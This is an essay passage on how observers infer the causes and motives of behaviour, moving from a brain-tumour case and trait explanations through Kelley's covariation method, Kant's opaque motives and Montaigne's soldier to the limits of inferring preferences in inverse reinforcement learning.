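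The evening before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache. Doctors found a tumour in the right orbitofrontal region, a part of the brain above the eyes that helps people control their impulses. After surgeons removed it, the behaviour stopped, and some months later he returned home. Then the headaches came back and he secretly began to collect pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had regrown, and surgeons removed it again.

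On their own, his tumour and the start of his offending could be a coincidence, since a few people will have a tumour and commit sexual offences by chance. The end of the offending after surgery is better evidence of a link, but he had also been convicted, was facing prison and had gone through a major operation, any of which might have frightened him into stopping. The relapse is harder to explain this way, because he still had every reason to behave well, and the behaviour returned at about the time the tumour did. He also relapsed before the scan, so he was not simply acting on the news that his tumour was back.

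For the tumour to be irrelevant, the behaviour would have had to start, stop and start again in step with it by chance. If, for illustration, each match had a one in ten chance of happening by coincidence, and the matches were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Each further match therefore makes coincidence a less likely explanation. The parole judges' breaks also removed a bodily state and let it return, but the judges saw different prisoners each time, so the cases changed along with the judges' condition, whereas the tumour case involved the same man throughout.

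The evidence is less complete than it seems. Burns and Swerdlow report that he resumed secretly collecting pornography, but not that he resumed making advances towards a child. The claim that he had no earlier interest in children depends largely on his own account.

The case also leaves open whether the tumour gave him a new desire or weakened his control over one he already had but had never acted on. Burns and Swerdlow lean towards a loss of control, partly because he had been interested in pornography since adolescence and still knew that what he was doing was wrong. He hid his collection, which suggests that he understood what others would think and planned around it. On that account, his reasons not to offend could restrain him only while his orbitofrontal region was healthy, though he still had those reasons after the tumour grew. In that case, the desire he acted on was his own, and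 the tumour explains why he acted on it that year and not before.

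## Temperament as a cause, and how it is inferred from conduct

In the tumour case, observers could compare a man with himself as his bodily state changed. They can't do the same for the manager's severity, because she is severe every day, and there is no scan for it. They infer her severity from her conduct and then use it to explain her conduct.

### Cause or summary

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. "She refused because she is severe" can seem equally empty. If "severe" means only that she often refuses things, the explanation is that she refused because she often refuses, but her earlier refusals did not cause this one.

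Some psychologists have used trait words to summarize how often a person did certain things over some period. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), thought that such words also describe what a person would do, much as calling a glass brittle means that it would break if something hit it. On his view, "she refused because she is severe" resembles "the glass broke because it was brittle". The request triggered her refusal, just as a stone hitting the glass triggered the break.

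One reply is that dispositions usually have an underlying basis. Opium contains morphine, which acts on receptors in the brain. People who attributed the sleep to a power in the opium, before morphine was known, were right to look for the cause there rather than in the warm bed or the patient's expectations. Similarly, explaining the refusal by the manager's severity isn't empty, because it makes the falsifiable claim that some lasting feature of her, whatever it is, makes her refuse more readily than most people would.

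The claim also supports predictions. If she is severe, she will probably turn down a request for a new chair, and if she moves to a department with plenty of staff, she will still refuse more often than her new colleagues.

The prediction about the new department is the more useful one, because a manager can have a long record of refusals without being severe. Suppose her team has been short-staffed for three years and she has refused most requests for leave. "She usually refuses" is then true and a good guide to what she will do next week, but an easygoing manager might have refused just as often in her position. If the firm hired four more people, an easygoing manager would start to agree, while a severe one would find other grounds for refusing.

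It is circular to say that a manager refused leave because she is severe if the refusal is the only evidence of her severity. A new employee who asks her for leave, is refused and concludes that she is severe has not learned why she refused. Colleagues who have seen her reject expenses claims over a missing receipt have separate evidence. But even they don't know what underlies her severity, which could be a dislike of risk or a belief that people take advantage of a soft manager. The two would lead her to act differently with an employee she trusted.

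### The causal history of a reason

A person's temperament can help cause an action without being their reason for it. *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* (Knobe and Malle, 2002) gives the example of Jessie, a mother who punishes her son. "Because she thought that he was the one who broke the window" gives her reason, but "Because she is a tyrant" does not, since Jessie would never have thought, "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son." If her tyranny played a part, it did so by leading her to have the reason she had. Knobe and Malle call such a factor part of the *causal history* of the reason.

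The distinction is part of Bertram Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour. According to *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007), anyone who explains an action by a reason assumes that the agent was aware of the reason and that the action was rational, given what the agent believed and wanted.

Citing the causal history of an action does not assume that the person was aware of the cause or that it made the action rational. If laziness is why Kim did not vote, she need not have thought about her laziness, and it does not make staying at home rational. Her reason may have been that she trusted none of the candidates. Her laziness might explain why this was enough to keep her at home, when a more energetic person with the same opinion would have gone to the polling station and spoiled the ballot paper.

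The manager's severity can work in the same way. Suppose two managers each see that two people out of eight are away. One asks the rest of the team whether anyone could cover, and the other refuses. The rota cannot explain the difference, because both managers saw the same gaps. Severity might explain it, if a severe manager is quicker to treat a gap as decisive. The gaps the second manager had in mind when she refused are still her reason, and her temperament would explain why she gave them so much weight.

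So an observer does not always have to choose between temperament and a reason. "She refused because the team was short-staffed" and "she refused because she is severe" can both be true of the same refusal. Knobe and Malle also count emotions and bodily states as possible parts of a causal history, so hunger that made the gaps look worse would belong there.

However, a trait need not affect a decision through the reason the agent gives. A manager's severity may lead her to treat gaps as a reason for her decision, or it may lead her to decide first and look for gaps afterwards. Malle's theory describes the kinds of explanation people give, but an observer cannot use it to determine which is true, because that depends on how the manager made the decision.

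### Kelley's covariation method

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain behaviour roughly as a scientist would, by looking at what it varies with. *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) describes the three comparisons this method uses. *Consistency* is whether the person behaves this way towards the same thing on other occasions. *Distinctiveness* is whether she behaves differently towards other things of the same kind. *Consensus* is whether other people behave as she does towards the same thing.

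Suppose the manager is responding to a request for leave in a short-staffed week. The observer checks how she handled other such requests (consistency), how she handled requests for fully staffed weeks (distinctiveness) and how other managers in the firm handled requests when they were short-staffed (consensus). The table gives two invented records that the observer might find.

| Requests refused | Record A | Record B |
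|---|---|---|
| This manager, short-staffed weeks | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| This manager, fully staffed weeks | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Other managers, short-staffed weeks | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Other managers, fully staffed weeks | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In record A, consistency is high, distinctiveness is low and consensus is low. She refuses nearly everything and other managers don't, so an observer using Kelley's method would attribute the refusal to something about her, such as her severity. If the other managers had also refused nine out of ten requests in short-staffed weeks, and she had refused few in fully staffed ones, the observer would attribute the refusal to the shortage. If she had usually agreed even in short-staffed weeks, consistency would be low, and the observer would look for something unusual about that afternoon, such as the missed lunch.

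Record B suggests a combination of causes. Cheng and Novick (1992) propose a way to measure this in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*. For a single factor, they subtract the proportion of cases with the effect when the factor is absent from the proportion when it is present. In record B, a shortage raises this manager's refusal rate from 0.2 to 0.9, a difference of 0.7, and other managers' from 0.1 to 0.3, a difference of 0.2. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 0.5, so a shortage affects her decisions much more than theirs, as we would expect if her severity made gaps weigh more with her. In record A the same calculation gives 0.1 minus 0.2, or −0.1, so there is no sign that her severity works through the gaps.

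The answer depends on which cases the observer compares. Cheng and Novick illustrate this with a forest fire. People blame the lightning and not the oxygen, because oxygen is present in every forest, whether or not it burns. If a fire broke out in a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, they might well blame the oxygen. When a factor is present in every case, an observer cannot tell from comparing them whether it matters. This manager's severity is present in all her own decisions, so it seems to explain nothing to an observer who looks only at those. In record B, her own decisions vary with the gaps, whereas the decisions of different managers in short-staffed weeks vary with who is deciding. An employee who compares her with his last manager and a director who compares this week with last week could therefore give different explanations, and both could be right.

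Covariation also does not establish causation. A falling barometer comes before storms without causing them, because a drop in air pressure causes both. If the firm gives its hardest deadlines to its strictest managers, the deadlines might make them refuse, rather than their strictness. Cheng and Novick describe checking for this by comparing cases where the suspected common cause is the same. The observer would compare strict and easygoing managers who face the same deadlines. This works only for common causes the observer has thought of.

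A deeper limitation is that reasons often do not explain why behaviour varies. Knobe and Malle imagine a woman rummaging through a cupboard because she wants to find the oregano. She may know that she rummages just as much on days when she wants a different herb. Wanting oregano then explains none of the variation in how often she rummages, but it is still why she is rummaging now. Likewise, a manager with record A might refuse one request because of a deadline, another because of the budget, and this one because two people are away. The gaps would then make little difference to how often she refuses, but they would still be her reason this time.

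Record B is open to the opposite mistake. Suppose she wants to refuse everyone but does so only when she has a respectable excuse. Her refusals would closely match the gaps in cover, even though she did not care about keeping the work covered. Alicke and colleagues note that Kelley's model has no place for intentions and motives. Its two main categories are causes inside the person and causes outside, so a manager who refuses requests in order to protect her team and one who refuses them out of spite would both be classed as acting from inside causes.

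### One act and the average of many

Kelley's method is most useful when people are fairly consistent, but psychologists have found that single acts are often a poor guide to other acts. In the 1920s, Theodore Newcomb studied daily records of boys' behaviour at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at table and how much time he spent alone. If boys had a general tendency to be outgoing, the talkative ones should also have spent less time alone. The average correlation between such behaviours was only about 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

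Walter Mischel reviewed decades of similar studies in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another seldom exceeded about 0.3. Mischel (2009) recalled that when tests failed to predict behaviour, researchers kept blaming the tests and nobody questioned the assumptions behind them. He had met the same problem when he helped select volunteers for the US Peace Corps. Many readers took his 1968 book to mean that lasting traits hardly exist.

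Seymour Epstein replied that the studies relied too heavily on single acts, which he considered too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait. One refusal depends on the request, the hour, the manager's mood and what she has just been reading. Over many occasions these influences tend to cancel out, leaving whatever is constant. In studies from 1979, he compared people's behaviour on odd-numbered days with their behaviour on even-numbered days. Their behaviour on two single days often had little in common, but averages over many days matched much more closely.

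A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 shows how large this effect can be. Treat what a person does on each occasion as her usual level plus a passing influence, and choose units so that the total variance across people is 1. If two single occasions correlate at *r*, differences in people's usual levels have variance *r*, and the passing influences have variance 1 − *r*. Averaging over *k* occasions leaves the usual level as it is but divides the variance of the passing influences by *k*. The correlation between one such average and another, known as the reliability of the average, is therefore

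*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which is the same as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation between single occasions is 0.2, the average of a person's conduct over 25 occasions has a reliability of (25 × 0.2) / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or about 0.86. Reliability is 0.56 for five occasions and 0.96 for a hundred. A correlation between two acts that looks negligible can therefore come from differences between people that are easy to see over a few months.

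But averaging past occasions helps much less in predicting the next act, because passing influences affect that act too. On the same assumptions, the average of 25 past occasions would correlate with a single new one at only about 0.42. Even with an unlimited number of past occasions, the correlation could rise only to about 0.45, the square root of 0.2.

Suppose that half of all managers are severe and refuse 72% of requests, while the other half are lenient and refuse 28%. The correlation between any two decisions by the same manager would then be about 0.2. Over 25 requests, a severe manager would refuse about 18 and a lenient one about seven, so an observer could nearly always tell them apart. But someone who predicted that a severe manager would refuse the next request would be right only 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

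Explaining a refusal is harder still, because lenient managers also refuse more than a quarter of requests. The observer cannot assume that a severe manager refused a request because she is severe, since it may have been one that almost anyone would refuse. Temperament can therefore predict well how a person acts on average while explaining any single act poorly.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the trait judgment. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, points out that people who call someone friendly or conscientious usually mean how that person will act over the long term. A director choosing a manager needs to know that, but the employee is asking about one refusal.

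Epstein's reply does not fully answer Mischel either, because stability over time is different from consistency across situations. The manager might refuse leave at the same rate every month for ten years but be generous about expenses. Averaging her decisions about leave would give a reliable measure of how she handles leave, but tell us little about whether she is severe in general. Mischel and Philip Peake found a similar pattern among college students in 1982. The students were fairly stable over time on a given measure of conscientiousness, but a student who was punctual for lectures was not much more likely than others to have tidy notes.

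Averaging can also hide what an observer wants to know. Epstein himself warned that inappropriate averaging loses information. In record B, the manager is very strict in short-staffed weeks and fairly generous in the others, but her overall rate of 11 refusals in 20 requests makes her look only moderately strict. The pattern is more useful than the average for explaining this refusal.

### What actors and observers say

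The manager says that she refused because two people were away, and the employee tells his friends that she refused because she is severe. In 1972 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people generally attribute their own actions to their situation, while observers attribute those actions to the person's lasting dispositions. Textbooks came to treat this as an established fact of social psychology.

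Malle tested whether people attribute their own conduct to their situation more than observers do, in a 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies from 113 articles. Malle and colleagues report that the average difference between actors and observers was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he scored the explanations and combined the studies. It fell to zero when he corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The expected difference appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones, with people blaming their situation for their failures and crediting themselves with their successes.

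In 20 studies, people explained behaviour in their own words and researchers sorted the answers into categories. These studies did find a moderate difference, averaging 0.32. Knobe and Malle suggest that the sorting could produce such a result. If the manager says she refused "because the team is short-staffed" and the employee says it was "because she thinks the team is short-staffed", a researcher who goes by the wording will classify the first answer as a cause in the situation and the second as a cause in the person, even though the two agree about why she refused. The employee added "she thinks" only because he hasn't seen the rota, or doubts it.

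Malle's own theory predicts a different asymmetry, which Knobe and Malle tested in six studies with over 600 participants and more than 5,000 explanations. Actors gave about one and a half times as many reasons as observers, and observers gave about twice as many causal histories as actors. Observers mentioned traits more often only because they gave more causal histories of every kind, including upbringing, circumstances and moods.

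Knobe and Malle attribute this mainly to what each side knows. Actors know, or believe they know, what they were thinking, while observers often have no idea and rely on whatever background information they have. This seems plausible for the employee. He did not see the manager look at the rota, but he has heard about her temper from everyone in the office, so his explanation may reflect what he knows more than what caused the refusal. Observers can read too much character into what people do, for example when they assume that an essay written to defend an assigned position expresses the writer's own opinion. But someone who knows the manager well may judge her temperament more accurately than she does.

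This does not mean that people mostly explain what others do by their traits. Korman and Malle (2016), in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons*, note that research on traits has mainly studied how people describe persons, not how they explain behaviour. The employee may be certain that the manager is severe and still wonder why she refused, because he has seen her agree on other days.

### Temperament and philosophy

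William James applied this kind of explanation to his own profession. In the first lecture of *Pragmatism* (1907), he argues that the history of philosophy is largely a clash of temperaments. "Tender-minded" thinkers are drawn to principles, free will, religion and optimism, and "tough-minded" ones to facts, fatalism, irreligion and pessimism. James says philosophers offer only impersonal reasons for their conclusions because temperament is "no conventionally recognized reason". But he thinks their temperament influences them more than any of their premises, by making the evidence seem stronger on one side.

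In Malle's terms, James places temperament in the causal history of a philosopher's reasons. For example, a philosopher's optimism makes the arguments for free will look better to him, but he doesn't offer it as a reason to believe that the will is free.

In *The Psychology of Philosophy*, David Yaden and Derek Anderson (2021) surveyed 314 professional philosophers about 30 philosophical questions and about their personality, well-being, interests and experiences, looking for links between the two. Philosophers with a greater interest in numbers were more likely to be physicalists, who think everything is physical. Those with lower well-being were more likely to be hard determinists, who think the causes of our actions leave no room for free will. Users of psychedelics or marijuana more often denied that morality is objective.

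These results give James only limited support. Yaden and Anderson found little or no evidence that general personality traits predicted philosophical views, and these traits are the survey's closest match to what James called temperament. Well-being and drug use can change from year to year, and may be consequences of a philosophical view as well as causes of it. For example, someone who becomes convinced that nobody is free might feel worse as a result.

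Even if an interest in numbers makes people more likely to become physicalists, arguments may still have influenced them. The interest might lead a philosopher to read more physics and find arguments that persuade her. If she would have remained undecided without those arguments, both they and the interest helped to produce her view. Another philosopher with the same interest might become convinced first and look for arguments afterwards. The survey cannot distinguish between the two, since both would report a liking for numbers and a belief in physicalism. It would help to know how each reacted when she discovered a flaw in her favourite argument. The argument probably contributed to her belief if she became less confident, but probably didn't if she simply found another one.

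The correlation doesn't refute anyone's arguments either. An argument for physicalism is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of who likes it. But the correlation can affect how much weight to give to philosophers' acceptance of a view. If many of them would have accepted physicalism whether or not the arguments were good, the number of physicalists is weaker evidence that physicalism is true. Temperament can also help people notice things. Someone who likes numbers may be better at spotting a statistical error, and a severe manager may notice a gap in the rota that an easygoing one would miss.

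## Why the same conduct fits different motives

Comparing the manager's decisions over many weeks can show what they vary with, but not which of two motives she has if both would lead her to the same decisions. In an example from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child. His customers get honest service, but they can't conclude that he is honest out of duty, because a shopkeeper who only wanted the trade that a good reputation brings would charge the same price.

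### Kant on hidden motives

Later in the book, Kant claims that experience can never establish with complete certainty that anyone has ever acted from duty alone. He imagines people who make a great sacrifice, examine themselves as strictly as they can, and find no motive except duty strong enough to explain it. Kant writes that a hidden impulse of self-love may still have been the real cause, and that people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have.

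Inferring a motive by ruling out the others works only if the list of possible motives is complete. A detective who clears everyone in the house except the butler can't conclude that the butler did it if a stranger might have climbed in through a window. Kant thinks that nobody can make a complete list of their own motives.

Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, calls this the Opacity Thesis and reads it as a strict limit on self-knowledge. He distinguishes two obstacles. However hard people introspect, they cannot discover the underlying character from which their principles come. They also tend not to notice their selfish motives, because they would rather not find them.

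Kant suggested that people could get around the first obstacle by inference, since anyone who has truly resolved to be better should see the change in how they live. Ware objects that people must then judge their own conduct, and they have an interest in judging it favourably. A shopkeeper who looks back on twenty years of honest prices will probably decide that he acted on principle.

Berg (2020), in *Kant on moral self-opacity*, replies that the strict reading would make acting from duty unintelligible. She argues that acting from duty, on Kant's own account, involves being conscious, as one acts, that the moral law is determining one's will. If nobody could ever know this about themselves, it is hard to see how anyone could act from duty. Berg accepts that Kant thought people very often misread their own motives, but denies that he thought it impossible to know them.

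Halper (2023), in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue*, answers that acting while conscious of a principle differs from being conscious that the principle is why one acts. The shopkeeper might think about his duty, feel respect for it and charge the honest price, even though the respect had no effect on the price. This is Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it, applied to the agent's view of himself. Halper seems right about Kant, who also wrote that the purity of an agent's disposition in any deed remains hidden from him. Berg's view resembles Anscombe's and has the same difficulty with people who are sincerely mistaken about why they acted.

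Halper also points out that Kant applies the thesis only to actions that conform to duty. A shopkeeper could still know that he overcharged a child out of greed. His customers could know this too, and they can learn more about his motives from a single overcharge than from many fair prices.

### Montaigne's soldiers

Michel de Montaigne had raised a similar worry two centuries earlier in his essay "Of the inconsistency of our actions" (1580). He tells of a soldier who served King Antigonus with great courage while suffering from a long illness. The king had his doctors cure the man, then noticed that the soldier fought with much less spirit. When the king asked why, the soldier said the cure had relieved him of the pains that had made him care so little for his life.

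Anyone would have called the soldier brave before he was cured. Montaigne concludes that one brave act does not prove a man brave, since a truly brave man would be brave on every occasion. He complains that writers choose a character for a man, interpret all his actions to fit it, and call any that will not fit pretence. To judge people properly, he says, we would have to look inside them and find what moves them. Since this is difficult and risky, he wishes fewer people would attempt it.

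His own story suggests an easier method than looking inside the soldier. Antigonus changed one of the conditions, without meaning to test anything, and the soldier's conduct changed with it.

### Belief and desire

People act on what they believe as well as on what they want, so a weaker want combined with a stronger belief can produce the same action. Suppose the manager would lose 8 units of goodwill by refusing leave, but would remove the risk of missing a deadline. She might think a missed deadline is 20% likely if she grants the leave and value avoiding it at 50 units, or think it is 50% likely and value avoiding it at only 20. She refuses in either case, because she expects to gain 10 units (0.2 × 50 or 0.5 × 20) and lose only 8.

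An observer who sees the refusal learns only that the probability multiplied by the value is more than 8. Varying the downside of refusing would help a little. Either sort of manager would stop refusing once the downside exceeded 10, so the observer could discover that the product is 10, but not which two numbers produced it. News about the risk would distinguish the two sorts of manager. If the manager comes to believe that a missed deadline is 30% likely, refusing is worth 15 to her if she values avoiding it at 50, but only 6 if she values avoiding it at 20. She would still refuse in the first case but would agree to the leave in the second.

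Even opposite motives can lead to the same act if the beliefs behind it also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She must either call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold and concede. She has a full house, and only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could be holding beats it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Her choice is rational if she wants the money and, judging by the cards, expects to win, but also if she wants to charm Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expects to lose. To tell which she wanted, an observer would have to see her play another hand in which she knew Bob's cards.

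People explain the same choice differently when they don't know what the person liked or knew. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) asked subjects to explain in writing why someone had eaten where he did, without giving them this information. Their explanations included that he didn't know a doughnut shop was open, that he wrongly thought a noodle shop was open, and that he preferred a different doughnut shop.

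Sometimes, though, an action reveals a belief and a want together. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) uses a task from earlier research in which a hungry student looks for a food truck and a wall hides one of the parking spots. Suppose he walks past a Korean truck, looks behind the wall, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. He probably did not know what was behind the wall, and he was hoping for something he liked better than either. If the only other truck in town sells Mexican food, that is probably his favourite. In the earlier research, a computer model that made inferences this way closely matched people's judgements.

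### Wants and planning

All these inferences depend on the assumption that people act fairly sensibly on their beliefs and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. Their paper is in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring people's wants from their actions, partly so that machines can help satisfy those wants.

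Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a *reward* and a *planner*. The reward is a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including good judgement, bias and habit. The two produce the *policy*, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and ask whether the observer could then infer the reward.

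A manager's conduct alone does not show what she wants, because any set of wants (a reward) is compatible with any pattern of conduct (a policy). Whatever she wants, she could have a way of planning that produces exactly the same conduct regardless. Suppose she refuses leave in short-staffed weeks and agrees to it in fully staffed ones. The table shows three combinations of wants and planning that would produce this conduct.

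| Split | What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | To refuse in short-staffed weeks and agree in the others | She does what she most wants |
| Self-defeating | To agree in short-staffed weeks and refuse in the others | She does what she least wants |
| Fixed habit | Nothing | She refuses in short-staffed weeks and agrees in the others, regardless of what she wants |

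In the rational split, the observer gives a reward of 1 to every action the person would take and 0 to every other action, and assumes that she picks the action with the highest reward. In the self-defeating split, the observer reverses the sign of every reward and assumes that she picks the action with the lowest. In the fixed-habit split, every reward is 0. All three give the same predictions about every request she will ever receive, so watching her for longer cannot help the observer choose between them.

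### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. They argue that this rule would choose the wrong split:

1. Any split that fits the manager's conduct contains enough information to reproduce it, because applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. No split can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for her conduct alone.
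2. Each split in the table is hardly longer than that program. The rational split, for instance, needs only a short addition meaning "she wants to do whatever this program does".
3. A realistic split needs much more. It might be that she wants the work covered and her staff content, but overestimates the danger of a gap when she is hungry. This account has to state how large her error is and when she makes it, and the extra detail does not improve any prediction.

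The third step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it with evidence that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of the error for each product. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct split is one character long.

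Even if the observer ruled out the three splits in the table, they could not use simplicity to distinguish a realistic split from one that reverses both the wants and the planner. The reversed split produces the same conduct with a program that is barely longer. For example, a manager's conduct could be explained by saying that she wants her team to cope and is fairly good at helping it, or that she wants it to fail and is equally bad at making it fail, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

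*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the pair, explains why this ambiguity matters more for wants than it does in physics. Suppose invisible angels push every particle as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore this theory because their predictions would be the same with or without the angels. But two accounts of a person's wants can predict all the same actions and still imply different ways to help. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want coffee, or may want to give it up but be unable to wake without it. Buying them a coffee machine would help in the first case but not in the second.

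Nobody seriously thinks the manager is trying and failing to ruin her team. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. Their result is about inferring motives from conduct alone, so it does not make motives unknowable. An observer who could inspect how Alice decides might find that she was estimating her chances from the cards rather than from Bob's manner, although it would be hard to tell these two processes apart in a human brain.

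The result also applies to more realistic disagreements. If the manager refuses more requests when she is hungry, she may care less about her staff at those times, or she may care just as much but misjudge the rota. Both accounts could fit everything she does. Even people who know her well might disagree about which is right, because they expect different amounts of selfishness and error from a hungry person.

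### What identification costs

Observers can narrow down the possible motives by assuming more. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that people act optimally, which excludes the self-defeating manager. But many rewards still fit the observed conduct. Someone who cares about nothing, for example, acts optimally whatever they do. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward that makes the observed conduct beat the alternatives by as much as possible.

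This rule will make a manager who slightly prefers to refuse look determined to refuse, because it sets the size of the margin by convention, not from anything the observer has seen. An observer who assumes that she acts optimally will also treat every refusal she made because she was tired or hungry as something she wanted.

A weaker assumption is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. In a common version, if refusing is worth *d* more to the manager than agreeing, she refuses with probability

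1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*λ*)),

where *λ* measures how erratic she is. If she refuses nine out of ten similar requests, *d* must be about 2.2*λ*. If she refuses six out of ten, it is only about 0.4*λ*. Her lapses therefore show how strongly she prefers refusing, as well as that she prefers it. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain, choices with this sort of noise can be more informative than error-free choices, which show only the order of someone's preferences.

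But the observer has to know *λ*, because a very erratic person with strong preferences can behave exactly like a less erratic person with weak ones. Real mistakes are also biased in one direction. If the manager always errs towards refusing just before lunch, an observer using the formula will mistake her error for a preference.

Another approach allows for people who fall short of the best conduct by different amounts. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine evidence from several such people and show that the set of possible rewards can only shrink as they add more people. But the observer must specify how far each person falls short, and cannot work that out from conduct alone.

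Even when people are erratic in a known way, it can be impossible to tell whether they value something for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose the manager stays late every Thursday. She may want only a promotion, or she may enjoy building up the sort of record that leads to one. The mathematics shows how these two wants can produce the same conduct. Let Φ(*s*) be any number attached to each situation *s*, such as the quality of her record so far, and let *γ* be the weight she gives to the next step compared with the present one. For every move from *s* to *s*′, add

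*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to her reward. Over a long sequence of moves, each term that one step adds is subtracted at the next, and all that remains is −Φ of the situation she started in. Every plan open to her starts from that situation, so every plan gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan is still the best.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of the reward remains unknown. With ten situations and three options in each, the reward consists of 30 numbers. The observer knows how often the manager chooses each option, but the three frequencies in a situation must add up to one, so each situation supplies only two independent facts. The observer therefore has 20 facts for 30 unknowns, which leaves ten numbers free.

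### Choices in varied conditions

Observing the same person under different conditions can help distinguish between motives. If the firm abolished the senior post, a manager who wanted only the promotion would start going home on time on Thursdays, while one who enjoyed building up her record would still stay late. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior in sufficiently different environments determines the whole reward, apart from a constant added to every reward value. Observing the same person act with two different degrees of concern for the future would also determine it to that extent.

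The proof assumes that the person wants the same things in every environment, and that the observer knows how erratic she is and what she expects her actions to lead to. The first assumption is doubtful for people. A manager who learns that she will never get a promotion may start to resent the firm and go home early on Thursdays, even though she used to enjoy the work.

More observations help only if they come from conditions in which the possible motives would lead to different conduct. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward ambiguous in another. Suppose the observer suspects that the manager refuses leave in order to look firm in front of her director. Ten more short-staffed weeks with the director in the next office would hardly test this, but one such week with the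 director abroad might. Several machine-learning methods now choose the next environment deliberately. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards inferred this way in earlier experiments carried over to new conditions better than those inferred from randomly chosen environments. Someone observing a real office usually can't choose the conditions and has to wait for them to change.

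Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the observed behaviour gives the same answer to the question at hand. An employee who only wants to know whether to ask for time off in a short-staffed week can predict a refusal without knowing the manager's motive. He needs to know the motive if the director is about to leave, or if he is deciding whether to hold the refusal against the manager.

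### When more observation would help

In most of these cases, the motive is unclear only because the observer has seen too little, or has seen it under the wrong conditions. News about the risk would help show whether a manager dreads a missed deadline or expects one. Curing Antigonus's soldier showed that he had been indifferent to death rather than brave. Often the observer never gets such evidence. If the soldier had died in battle before his cure, Antigonus would have remembered him as brave, and nobody could have shown otherwise from his conduct.

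In other cases, even *all possible conduct* leaves the motive open. The three splits in the table imply the same conduct in every situation, so only further assumptions or another kind of evidence, such as how the manager's mind works, can separate them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) regard some of this ambiguity as superficial because it concerns only how the observer writes the reward down. For example, doubling every number doesn't change what the person prefers. They show that observing the person in well-chosen environments can remove the rest, but they assume that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without that assumption, the ambiguity may remain however many environments the observer sees.

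Kant's shopkeeper belongs partly in each group. If he is honest only to keep his customers, he should be willing to overcharge a tourist who will never come back, and an observer could check whether he does. If he returns the tourist's overpayment, he may have wanted the tourist's good opinion, and the observer could look for a case in which the tourist would never have found out. Each specific selfish motive would lead him to cheat in some situation, so his honesty there would be evidence against it. But the claim that he has some hidden selfish motive, never specified, predicts nothing, so no amount of honesty could refute it. Kant was right that we cannot be certain the shopkeeper acted from duty, but a man who has passed up many safe chances to cheat is probably not honest just for the sake of trade.

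## How learning of one cause changes belief in another

Kant's shopkeeper seems less principled once we notice that honest prices are good for trade. We now need his sense of duty less to explain his prices, though we have learned nothing that counts against it. Harold Kelley's covariation method compares behaviour across many occasions, but in the early 1970s he also described two principles that people apply to a single action, such as the shopkeeper's pricing.

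According to Harold Kelley's *discounting principle*, people give less weight to one possible cause of an action when another plausible cause was present. An employee whose manager refused a request for leave may become less sure that gaps in the rota were the reason after learning that the manager had missed lunch. According to the *augmentation principle*, people give more weight to whatever favoured an action if something else made it harder or riskier. If the manager refused even though the director had just told her to approve more leave, the employee can be more confident that the manager felt strongly about something.

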